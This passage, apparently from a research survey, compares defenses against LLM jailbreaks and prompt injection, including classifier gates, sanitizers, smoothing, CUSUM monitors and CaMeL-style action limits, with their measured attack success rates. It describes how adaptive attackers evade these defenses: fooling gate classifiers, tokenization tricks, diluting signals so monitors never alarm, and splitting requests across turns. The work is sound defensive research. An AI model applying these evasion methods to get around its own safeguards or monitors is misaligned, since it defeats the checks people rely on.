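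But the optimized prompts were weak even against the undefended model, where ordinary jailbreaks in fluent English were far more effective, succeeding between 81.5 and 98.0 percent of the time. One of these ordinary jailbreaks, which uses role-play, still succeeded 30.0 percent of the time with the gate in place. Because the adaptive attack did so much worse than fixed prompts, its low ASR is weak evidence about the worst case. The classifier's perfect record is more informative, since it shows that the attacker never kept the gate from triggering. It is unknown whether a better search would have succeeded.

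On a transformer, an attack on the complete defense raised ASR from 3.7 to 15.3 percent. Bosco and Srinivasan also attacked a version that steered every reply without a classifier, and that attack failed. They conclude that the classifier was the only part of the defense the attacker could exploit.

In the catch-and-miss formula, the attacker therefore succeeded by lowering the catch rate c and could do little about p, the share of caught attacks that still do harm. Steering every reply would remove that opening, but on Falcon-Mamba it made the model refuse 86.0 percent of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with 12.0 percent both with the gate and with no defense. The gate therefore lets harmless prompts through unchanged but adds no protection of its own. A much simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same classifier fires, protected the model equally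 well.

Two of the classifier's failures occurred without an adaptive attacker. On RWKV-6, another model without attention, the classifier recognized every harmful request in plain form but none when the requests were placed inside a well-known jailbreak text. On both transformers and on a model that mixes the two designs, classifiers trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template. They had learned to recognize the template rather than the harm, much as one early image detector had learned to recognize bright border pixels. Training on harmless requests in jailbreak templates fixed this in most cases.

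### Corrupting a graded gate

A gate can also set the strength of the intervention. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, did this for models that turn text into images. Their defense adds a learned vector v to the user's prompt, which steers the model away from sexual, violent and other unwanted pictures. A classifier estimates how toxic the prompt is, as a number γ between 0 and 1, and the defense adds

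v′ = γ·v.

A prompt with γ = 1 gets the full push and one with γ = 0 gets none.

Jing and colleagues then attacked the classifier with full knowledge of it. They directly changed the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do, so the test measures how fragile the classifier is more than how easily someone could exploit it.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
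|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score, harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Average toxicity score, harmless prompts | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Harmful prompts classified correctly | 99.13% | 69.63% |
| Harmless prompts classified correctly | 93.00% | 81.50% |
| Unsafe images | 6.25% | 11.00% |

The attack damaged the score much more than the defense. One likely reason is that the gate is graded. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.59 still receives 59 percent of the usual push, whereas an on-or-off gate with a threshold of 0.6 would give it no push. But scores varied widely around the average. The classifier placed nearly a third of the harmful prompts on the harmless side, and those received a much weaker push.

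Harmless prompts also received higher scores, so the defense changed images it should have left nearly untouched, and those images matched their prompts less well. An attacker who can disturb a gate can therefore cause both kinds of selector error at once.

Jing and colleagues also attacked the training of the vector v, leaving the classifier alone. Unsafe images rose to 9.13 percent, a smaller increase than the attack on the gate caused, and image quality barely changed. The two attackers had different capabilities, so this difference is only weak evidence that the gate is the more vulnerable part.

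### PISanitizer and the limits of a designer's own test

PISanitizer deletes the tokens that draw a model's attention when it follows every instruction in a text. *PISanitizer* reports six adaptive attacks, each tested on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several documents to answer. The attacker knew the protected model's weights, the user's request and how the sanitizer works. The two attacks that used automated search had 500 rounds to improve their text.

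| Aim of the attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at least one of several copies in place | 82% | 4% |
| Persuade the sanitizing model to stay inactive | 40% | 3% |
| Persuade the sanitizing model to ignore its task | 39% | 0% |
| Break up the run of suspicious tokens | 35% | 3% |
| Work on the main model and attract little attention | 62% | 0% |
| Only attract little attention | 62% | 4% |

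The results in the right-hand column look excellent, but the other column shows that attacks designed to evade the sanitizer were weaker even without a defense. On the same questions, a standard optimized attack that ignored the sanitizer succeeded 96 percent of the time without a defense. Adding the goal of attracting little attention lowered this to 62 percent, and three of the hand-written attacks did worse. This loss may partly reflect the dilemma that PISanitizer is supposed to create and partly reflect poor searches. When the two goals conflicted during the search, the designers dropped one of them.

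The later test by Geng and colleagues makes poor searches the more likely explanation. Their attacker saw only the defended system's behavior, yet succeeded 86 percent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the designers' 4 percent, because the protected model, tasks and success criteria were different. Still, attackers with less access did far better than attackers with more. Athalye and colleagues list this as another warning sign, since anyone with full access could have ignored the extra information and run the same attack.

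Repeatedly rewriting the injection and checking the result would be a harder test of the defense than a gradient-guided search, though a designer who knows every weight may be tempted to rely on the search.

### Human attackers against CommandSans

Das and colleagues had human experts attack CommandSans. The experts could plant one email in an email agent's inbox, and the agent then received a fixed request to summarize messages on a certain subject. An attack succeeded if the agent leaked the summaries or sent a particular message the attacker wanted. The attackers had the source code but not the tagger's weights. They could switch the defense off to practice, and the interface showed which parts of their email CommandSans had removed, so they could revise and try again.

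The attackers made 360 submissions. Their attack success rate was 34.37 percent without CommandSans and 2.82 percent with it, or about ten successes. Many submissions would have failed even without the defense, so it is fairer to compare the two rates: attacks succeeded about 8 percent as often with CommandSans as without it.

Counting submissions still makes the defense look stronger than it is, because people learn from their failures. An attacker who fails 30 times and then finds a method that works has a success rate of 3 percent, but can reuse the method from then on. The experts found two such methods. One changes how text divides into tokens, which can mislead a token-level classifier even when the main model still understands the text. The other appeared in a single submission that gave the agent no explicit instruction.

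Das and colleagues trained the extended version of CommandSans after the challenge, partly to close the first gap. Its ASR was 1.69 percent, but on a static set of attacks that people had aimed at the earlier version. New attackers who could see what the extended version removes might find new gaps.

Keeping the tagger's weights secret may have helped CommandSans, although secrecy gave little protection to the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied. CommandSans does not test an attacker who trains a close copy of the tagger and practices on it. The copy would not be hard to make, since Das and colleagues describe the training data and the small public model they started from.

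### The same attackers against a defense without a gate

If attackers mainly exploit the selector, a defense without one should lose less effectiveness when they adapt. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests such a defense, which subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every token in text returned by a tool, such as a web page or an email. The defense requires knowing where untrusted text begins and ends, but not which part of it is suspicious.

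Russinovich tested CounterSteer with AutoDojo, an attack benchmark that repeatedly rewrites each injection after observing what the defended agent does. After six rounds, the attack success rate on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was 67.3 percent without a defense and 17.5 percent with CounterSteer. On Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, it was 73.0 and 18.8 percent. The unmodified starting texts already succeeded 14.7 percent of the time against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, so the six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 points.

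Knowing the exact direction and strength of the steering also helped the attacker little. An optimized attack compromised the defended agent in 2 of 52 cases, while the same attack texts succeeded in 22 of 52 on the undefended model. This search, too, started from a weak position, because plain injections without optimization had succeeded in 26 of the 52.

These tests covered attempts to make the agent act on an injected instruction. A different search tried 24 wordings for each sample. At least one wording succeeded in 3 of 18 attempts to make the agent use a tool of the attacker's choosing, and in 13 of 18 attempts to change only a detail in an action the user had requested, such as the content of a message. Mild wordings worked best. Russinovich had derived the steering direction from instructions that claim authority, and mild wording seems to produce too little of that signal for a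 fixed amount of steering to matter. An always-on defense has no selector for an attacker to evade, but it can still be much less sensitive to some attacks than to others.

The same search for ways to change a detail allows a comparison with other defenses on gpt-oss-20b:

| Defense | What it does | Samples with at least one success | Share of all wordings that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
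| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | Removes selected parts of the model's stored activations | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | Steers every token from a tool | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | Retrains the model | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CachePrune, the selective defense in this group, barely slowed the attacker, although it had lowered the static ASR on AgentDojo from 48.3 to 21.6 percent. The two tests involve different kinds of attack, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. SecAlign did best, but its training had included the same families of wording. Nasr and colleagues attacked its successor, MetaSecAlign, with more effort and reached an ASR of 96 percent.

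AGRI, another selective defense, did much better. When a classifier detects a likely injection, AGRI supplies the opening of the model's reasoning. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo succeeded against AGRI 14.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than against CounterSteer. However, AGRI retained only 78.0 percent of the undefended model's utility on harmless tasks, compared with 90.6 percent for CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did not reduce utility but gave weaker protection than CounterSteer.

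So a gate does not automatically make a defense easier to beat. However, AutoDojo looks for any injection that works and doesn't specifically target AGRI's classifier. An attack that targeted the classifier might succeed more often. Russinovich also built the versions of AGRI and CachePrune used here from published descriptions, and the original designers might have gotten better results.

### Static and adaptive results compared

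The results described earlier for Token Highlighter and SafePTR come from jailbreak methods and benchmarks that predate the defenses. They don't cover attacks designed to manipulate the scores directly. Testing against such attacks is especially important for SafePTR because its score, unlike Token Highlighter's, doesn't measure a token's influence on the model.

The table lists the tests that have both a static and an adaptive figure, and the human test of CommandSans. The rows differ in models, tasks and judges, so figures are best compared within a row. For GTM, the adaptive figure is for the stronger of the two successful attacks. For PromptSafe, both figures are shares of unsafe images.

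| Defense and test | What the attacker knew | Static ASR (%) | Adaptive ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTM, smaller change to the image | Model and defense | 0.91 | 19.09 |
| GTM, larger change to the image | Model and defense | 0.00 | 31.82 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan's gate, Falcon-Mamba | Model and defense | 5.0 to 30.0 | 1.0 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan's gate, transformer | Model and defense | 3.7 | 15.3 |
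| PromptSafe | Model and defense, with direct access to the prompt's internal representation | 6.25 | 11.00 |
| PISanitizer, designers' test | Model and defense | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| PISanitizer, test by Geng and colleagues | Visible behavior only | 4 to 11 | 86 |
| CommandSans, human attackers | Source code and removed text, but not the weights | No static test on this agent | 2.82 |
| CounterSteer, AutoDojo on gpt-oss-20b | Visible behavior only | 14.7 | 17.5 |

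## Designs that depend less on the selector

A gated defense fails when its selector picks the wrong tokens. Some designs avoid this by trying every possible removal, choosing tokens at random, or adding up signals that are too weak to act on individually. Others limit the damage from attacks they miss. Each design relies on its own assumption, which an attacker can try to violate.

### Trying every removal

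*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes Erase-and-Check, a defense that doesn't have to find the adversarial tokens. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request so that the filter no longer recognizes it. If d is at least 20, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request.

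Let P be a harmful request and a the appended text. If a has at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so the procedure flags P + a whenever the filter flags P. Over any set of harmful requests,

share of P + a flagged by Erase-and-Check ≥ share of P flagged by the filter.

The right-hand side involves no attack, so a defender can measure it on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured a detection rate of 92 percent for a filter based on Llama 2. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 test requests. On these requests, no suffix within the length limit can lower detection below those figures, even if the attacker knows the whole defense. But the 120 requests came from the same collection as DistilBERT's training data, and the guarantee is weaker wherever the filter recognizes fewer harmful requests.

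If the attacker can insert a block of text anywhere, the defender has to try every starting point and every length. If the added tokens may be scattered, the defender has to try every subset of up to d tokens. The table shows the number of filter calls for a received prompt of n tokens, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Filter calls | n = 40, d = 6 | n = 40, d = 20 |
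|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 4.6 million | 620 billion |

The guarantee still holds if an attacker scatters the tokens, but checking it becomes too slow to be practical. Checking a harmless prompt for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds with DistilBERT, and the prompts averaged about 14 tokens. A prompt ten times as long has more than a million times as many subsets to check.

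More calls also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each call had an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, 21 calls would reject 2 percent of harmless prompts and 611 calls would reject 46 percent. In practice the errors overlap because the versions of the prompt are so similar. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on harmless prompts with pieces missing, and it wrongly rejected fewer than 2 percent of harmless prompts when checking for a block of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy faster as the number of calls grew.

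The guarantee is strong because the system rejects a prompt if any version of it is flagged. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same versions could not guarantee detecting suffixes longer than d/2. They see little risk in the stricter rule, since a user has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. That argument is weaker for prompt injection, because someone who plants text in a web page may want the system to reject the page.

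Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions without a guarantee. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to erase, so it depends on a selector again. It caught 76 percent of attacks with 20-token suffixes that had reduced the plain filter's detection rate to zero. Another version, which checks a random 30 percent of the possible suffix deletions, caught more than 90 percent. These are static results, because the suffixes were designed to fool the filter without accounting for how either version chooses its deletions.

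### Two rounds of masks for images

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, protect image classifiers against patches in a similar way. The defender decides on the largest patch to guard against and prepares a set of masks, at least one of which will cover the patch wherever it is. The defender doesn't know which mask that is, and the patch can still control the label under all the others. PatchCleanser finds the right label in three steps:

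1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one and classify the image again with every possible second mask added. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the most common label.

The guarantee covers every image that the model labels correctly under all pairs of masks when no patch is present. Suppose such an image shows a dog, and a patch makes the model label it "cat". The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", so the first-round labels can't all be "cat". If "cat" is a minority label, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives "dog", so "cat" fails the test. If "cat" is the most common label, then "dog" is a minority label, and the mask that produced it already covers the patch. Every second mask then also gives "dog", so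 PatchCleanser returns "dog".

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, about 2 percent of the area, PatchCleanser needs 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels. A normal image usually takes 36 classifications, and the worst case takes 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296. With a strong classifier on ImageNet, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9 percent of normal images correctly, compared with 84.8 percent for the undefended model. It guaranteed the right label for 62.1 percent of images against any patch of that size, while PatchGuard, which needs a special kind of network, guaranteed 26.0 percent. PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image, roughly 15 times as long as PatchGuard. According to *PatchDEMUX* (2025), it was still the leading defense of its kind for images with a single label.

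PatchCleanser doesn't need to know where the patch is, but it needs an upper limit on the patch's size. Overestimating the size does little harm, but the guarantee no longer applies if the patch is larger than expected. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. On a sample of 500 images, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the right label for 63.2 percent against one patch covering 2 percent of the picture, but for 45.8 percent against two patches covering 1 percent each. The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, but the defender has to hide more of the picture to be sure of covering both patches.

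### Leaving the choice to chance

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of jailbreaks that append gibberish to a prompt. Changing 10 percent of the characters in the gibberish usually stops the attack from working. The defense makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge then decides which answers are harmful. If most are, the defense returns one of the harmful answers; otherwise, it returns one of the others.

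If α is the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy, the defense succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, voting gives a success rate of 99 percent when α = 0.8 but only 3 percent when α = 0.2, so it improves a good defense and worsens a bad one.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. In a prompt of 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, the defense with q = 10 percent alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. An attack that fails after five suffix changes would then fail on nearly every copy. But an attack that still works after 16 suffix changes would work on every copy, so the vote wouldn't help.

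Optimized suffixes often stop working when some of their characters are changed. With more than six altered copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM lowered their ASR from 98 percent to below 1 percent on Vicuna and from 51 percent to below 1 percent on Llama 2. Even two copies, with 10 percent of the characters replaced, lowered it to 13.9 percent on Vicuna. SmoothLLM only about halved the ASR of an attack written in fluent language on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the protection against such attacks as moderate and replaces the character changes with paraphrases and summaries.

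SmoothLLM multiplies the computation for every reply by N, and its random changes also damage harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5 percent of the characters altered, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent for Llama 2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 percent for Vicuna.

The attacker can't control the random draws but can retry, and voting protects well against retries if the attack fails on most copies. An attack that works on one altered copy in ten has about a 0.015 percent chance of winning a vote among ten copies, and 20 attempts raise that only to 0.3 percent, compared with 88 percent without the vote, as calculated earlier. But an attack that works on seven copies in ten wins the vote 85 percent of the time, so an attacker benefits from finding inputs that survive most draws. Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack optimized against a version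 of SmoothLLM that they had simplified to make optimization possible. It did no better than attacks that ignored the defense. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the simplified version may not have represented the real defense well.

Random token gates, like those that Eshraghi and colleagues studied, choose which tokens to steer at random, without a vote. Retrying would hardly change the total number of steered tokens. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability p = 0.5 of being steered, the gate steers between 86 and 114 tokens about 95 percent of the time. Retrying would help more with the first few tokens, which can determine whether the model refuses. All of the first five go unsteered in one reply out of 32, so an attacker who tries 50 times has an 80 percent chance of getting at least one such reply. To prevent this, a defender could steer every early token and use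 the random gate only for later ones.

Flipping one coin for a whole block of tokens would be much worse for security. With p = 0.5, half of all replies would receive no steering, and two attempts would produce at least one unsteered reply 75 percent of the time.

### Adding up weak signals

Adding up the scores of neighboring tokens can expose a dispersed attack, but the defender has to choose the length of the window in advance. CUSUM, a classic method for detecting when a process changes, doesn't need a fixed window. It keeps a running total,

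Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Gᵢ reaches a threshold h. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, apply it to the turns of a conversation in an audit of jailbreak defenses, and the same rule could run over tokens.

The increment ℓᵢ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is in attacks divided by how common it is in harmless text. A score that is twice as common in attacks adds log 2, or about 0.7, and one that is half as common subtracts the same amount. The total never falls below zero, so a long harmless opening can't offset the increases from a later attack.

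The increments below are invented, and the threshold is 3.

| Item | ℓ, steady attack from item 4 | G | ℓ, diluted attack | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

No item in the steady attack scores above 0.8, but the total passes 3 at item 8. The last zero, at item 3, also indicates where the attack began, which a gated defense could use to decide what to delete. The diluted attack has equally strong signals, but the attacker follows each one with something that looks especially harmless, so the total keeps returning to zero. The alarm would never sound, however long the attack continued.

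Gary Lorden proved that no other rule with the same strict limit on false alarms detects a change much sooner than CUSUM in the worst case. As Pratap and colleagues stress, this guarantee requires the increments to average below zero in harmless text and above zero once an attack begins. The diluted attack violates the second condition.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. If the likelihood ratios are accurate, false alarms are on average at least eʰ items apart. For h = 3, that is only about 20 items, far too few in practice. Raising h to 11.5 increases this to about 100,000 items, but an attack that adds 0.6 per item then continues for about 19 items before the alarm, and one that adds 0.1 continues for about 115, so a short attack may end before it is detected.

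### Limiting what a missed attack can do

The designs above try to stop an attack from influencing the model. When the model is an agent, a defender can also restrict its actions. In the catch-and-miss formula, this lowers q, the share of missed attacks that do harm. With the earlier invented numbers, where attackers had reduced the catch rate to 40 percent, lowering q from 80 to 1 percent would cut the attack success rate from 48.8 to 1.4 percent.

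CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the original design. One model sees the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads web pages and messages and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks those records and allows or blocks the call.

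Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the channel. It can still cause the second model to extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block that message, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel.

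CaMeL's policies provide much of its security but also cause much of its loss in utility. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on one model without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, every attack failed but utility collapsed.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. On AgentDojo, 20 of 13,935 attacks (0.14 percent) succeeded, compared with 16.66 percent without a defense. But with no attack under way, the agents completed only 24.9 percent of their tasks, compared with 59.4 percent without CaMeL, and an average run used 94,000 tokens instead of 28,000. Part of the loss comes from weak models writing faulty programs. For one model, 68 percent of runs ended without a working program, compared with 3.3 percent for the largest of three Gemma 4 models.

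Small models are probably not the whole explanation, though. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defenses with a recent model on newly written attack cases. CaMeL lowered ASR from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, the lowest in the comparison, but its utility was 27.5 percent. The sanitizer PromptArmor left ASR at 7.5 percent with 90 percent utility. CaMeL also has to write its program before it sees any tool output, so the tools' documentation must describe what they return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to two standard benchmarks that lacked it, but describes this as a modest, one-time task.

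Restricting actions works less well if the agent's own model writes the restrictions. Xu and colleagues tested three such systems, and attacks succeeded against them on 11 to 14 of the 15 models. Their design, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' technical descriptions. It fixes the list of consequential actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, and it requires every recipient, amount and destination to appear in the user's request or be confirmed by the user. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but utility without an attack was only 28.1 percent.

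*SPILLWAY* allows more by distinguishing between kinds of data. Tools return some values in fixed fields, such as an email's sender or a channel's members, and others as free text, such as an email's body. Besides using the sanitizer described earlier, SPILLWAY checks where each action is directed. If a recipient or account appears in tool output but not in the user's request, it normally has to come from a fixed field and must not also appear in free text. The agent can therefore reply to an email's sender but not write to an address mentioned in the email's body.

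The check doesn't depend on how an injection is worded, so the attacker gains nothing by making it look harmless. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the check kept every action away from the attacker's targets even with the sanitizer switched off. But it also blocks legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address given in meeting notes. SPILLWAY lets a language model reconsider some of these refusals, unless the sanitizer removed text containing the target. These exceptions can make the sanitizer's misses dangerous again. In a test without the sanitizer, the model reconsidering refusals approved a payment to the attacker's account.

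Agents using the full SPILLWAY defense directed no action to an attacker's target in 2,847 standard attacks on three models. Without an attack, their utility was 52.2 percent, compared with 54.0 percent for undefended agents, and the defense added less than one model call per task. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6 percent of the time, but the researchers replayed its attacks without letting it adapt to SPILLWAY. They did not run CaMeL in their comparison.

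SPILLWAY's guarantee covers only where an action is directed, so an injection could still put false information into a message to the right person or into the agent's answer. The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't write in the fixed fields, but anyone who sends an email puts their own address in the sender field.

Tracking where data comes from also can't help when the user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. If someone has altered the document, the user has in effect authorized the attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds such cases among the few remaining failures of several independently built systems and describes them as a limit of the whole approach. Restricting actions also doesn't help against a jailbreak if the harm is in the text of the reply.

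### Costs and assumptions compared

The figures below come from different tasks and models, so they indicate the kind of cost more than its relative size.

| Design | Extra computing | Effect on harmless inputs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-Check, suffixes | d filter calls | Rejects up to 3% of prompts | The attack adds at most d tokens, and the filter recognizes the original request |
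| PatchCleanser | 36 to 1,296 classifications in total | Accuracy falls from 84.8% to 83.9% | The patch is no larger than planned, and the model copes with two masks |
| SmoothLLM | N replies instead of one, plus a judge | Accuracy falls by about 6 points with 20 copies | Small random changes break the attack |
| Random token gates | Almost none | Less fluent text, but better than steering every token | Nearly every draw includes enough of the tokens that matter |
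| CUSUM | One score per item | Depends on the threshold | Scores rise on average during an attack |
| CaMeL | More than three times as many tokens | Completed tasks fall from 59.4% to 24.9% on mostly small models | The user's request is trustworthy, and the policies cover the harmful actions |
| SPILLWAY | Less than one model call per task | Completed tasks fall from 54.0% to 52.2% | Attackers write only free text |

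Some of these assumptions are much easier to violate than others. A jailbreaker can exceed a limit on added tokens by writing more, whereas someone who sticks a patch on a road sign has limited room. An attacker's ability to make an attack survive random changes, or to keep its average score low, depends on how much they can disguise it without weakening it. Evading a selector depends on the same tradeoff. CaMeL and SPILLWAY avoid that tradeoff for the actions they control, because their checks don't have to recognize the attack.

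## Harm that lies in no particular token

A token selector can't pick out the harm in a semantic attack, because the harm lies in the meaning of the whole text rather than in particular tokens. The same is true of a veiled threat such as "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop." Each of its words also appears in many harmless sentences, so neither a person nor a selector could correctly mark some of them as the threatening ones.

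Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt, with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, that contains no compact set of tokens whose removal would neutralize it. Typical forms are role-play, hypothetical scenarios and goals split over several messages.

Not every fluent jailbreak meets the second condition. Many wrap a plainly harmful request in a story, and weakening the story can make the model refuse. Token Highlighter produced refusals this way on some role-play prompts, and Kumar and Ahuja restored refusals by changing a handful of activations. But if the request itself is worded so that the model does not recognize it as harmful, the defense has no separate story to weaken.

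### An audit that predicted the failures

Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from more than 40 public sources, and collected 13,800 records across all models and settings. Before inspecting the data, they wrote down the condition each defense relies on and the pattern that should appear if semantic attacks violate that condition.

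Besides SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, the audit covers two defenses that rewrite the prompt and take a majority vote over the results. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks a random 30 percent of the tokens and has the model fill them in. Semantic Smoothing rewords the prompt. A fifth defense, perplexity filtering, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The table shows the average ASR over the six models.

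| Defense | Condition it relies on | Predicted pattern | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | Small random changes break the attack | ASR no lower than without a defense | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a block of text at the end | Same ASR however much text is erased | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Filling the gaps removes the attack | The model restores the attack | 10.66% |
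| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack | ASR no lower than without a defense | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filtering | Attacks are improbable text | Almost no detections | 11.53% |

The sixth defense monitors conversations, and its results are not comparable with these.

Erase-and-Check closely matched its prediction. Erasing 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt, up to 198 tokens on average, left the attack success rate at 13.16 percent. In all 1,800 records, the filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a prompt, so erasing text never exposed a request that the filter had overlooked. However, the test erased text only from the end, so a harmful passage in the first half would have survived every deletion. The test therefore cannot show that no continuous stretch of text carries these attacks, as Pratap and colleagues conclude.

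The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed through it. Its designers had warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

Rewriting is poorly suited to stopping this kind of attack, since a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the harm. Semantic Smoothing raised the attack success rate on both of the vulnerable models. Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks random tokens, did better than predicted on IBM's Granite 4.1, where it halved the rate from 56 to 28 percent, a drop too large to be chance. The masking evidently disrupted some of these prompts, so the harm was not always as evenly spread across tokens as the definition requires.

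### How much the audit proves

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite answered 56, for an average of 13.33 percent across the six models. The defenses could therefore improve refusal rates on only those two.

Many of the differences in the table are probably noise. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet ASR with this defense rose from 0 to 11 percent on DeepSeek-R1, from 0 to 4 percent on Gemma 4 and from 0 to 1 percent on OLMo 3.1. Newly generated replies or judge errors could explain these increases.

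The perplexity filter detected nothing, so it cannot have caused the drop in attack success rate from 13.33 to 11.53 percent. A separate rule in the same setup, based on token ratios, filtered 803 records and may explain part of the drop.

The audit claims that a defense can make a model less safe. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 percent (p ≈ 0.03). This was one of thirty comparisons, and the auditors did not correct for multiple testing, so the increase needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

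In 283 of the Erase-and-Check records, the filter classified every version of the prompt as unsafe, yet the audit counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defense missed. The original Erase-and-Check design would have stopped all 283, so the audited version may differ from it.

The prompts came from public collections and were not adapted to any particular defense. The failures are more telling because ordinary prompts were enough to cause them, but an attacker who adapted could do better. The evidence about token selectors is indirect, since none of the six defenses scores tokens and acts on the highest-scoring ones, although Erase-and-Check also assumes that the attack occupies a limited part of the text.

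### Requests split over several messages

An attacker can also split a harmful goal across several messages that each look harmless. A selector that examines one message at a time then has even less to find. Pratap and colleagues tested 1,000 four-turn conversations per model, with a monitor that added up evidence using the CUSUM rule.

| Model | ASR, single prompt, no defense | ASR, four turns, with monitor | Conversations with an alarm |
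|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 75.7 | 12.7 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 56.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

A model's refusal of single prompts poorly predicted its behavior over four turns. DeepSeek-R1 was among the safest models on single prompts but the most vulnerable over four turns.

The monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, or 87.9 percent. Even if every alarm had ended the conversation in time, the average ASR would have fallen only from 42.1 to 37.0 percent. The monitor also raised an alarm in 15.1 percent of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. These count as false alarms in the audit, but some were presumably failed attacks, in which an alarm is correct.

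CUSUM requires scores that rise on average once an attack begins, and here they apparently did not. The problem may lie more in the scores than in monitoring in general. A keyword scorer produced them in half of the conversations, but split-up requests avoid suspicious words. The auditors also chose the CUSUM rule, because the monitor's designers had not specified how to add up evidence. The designers had reported a 93 percent success rate on their own benchmark.

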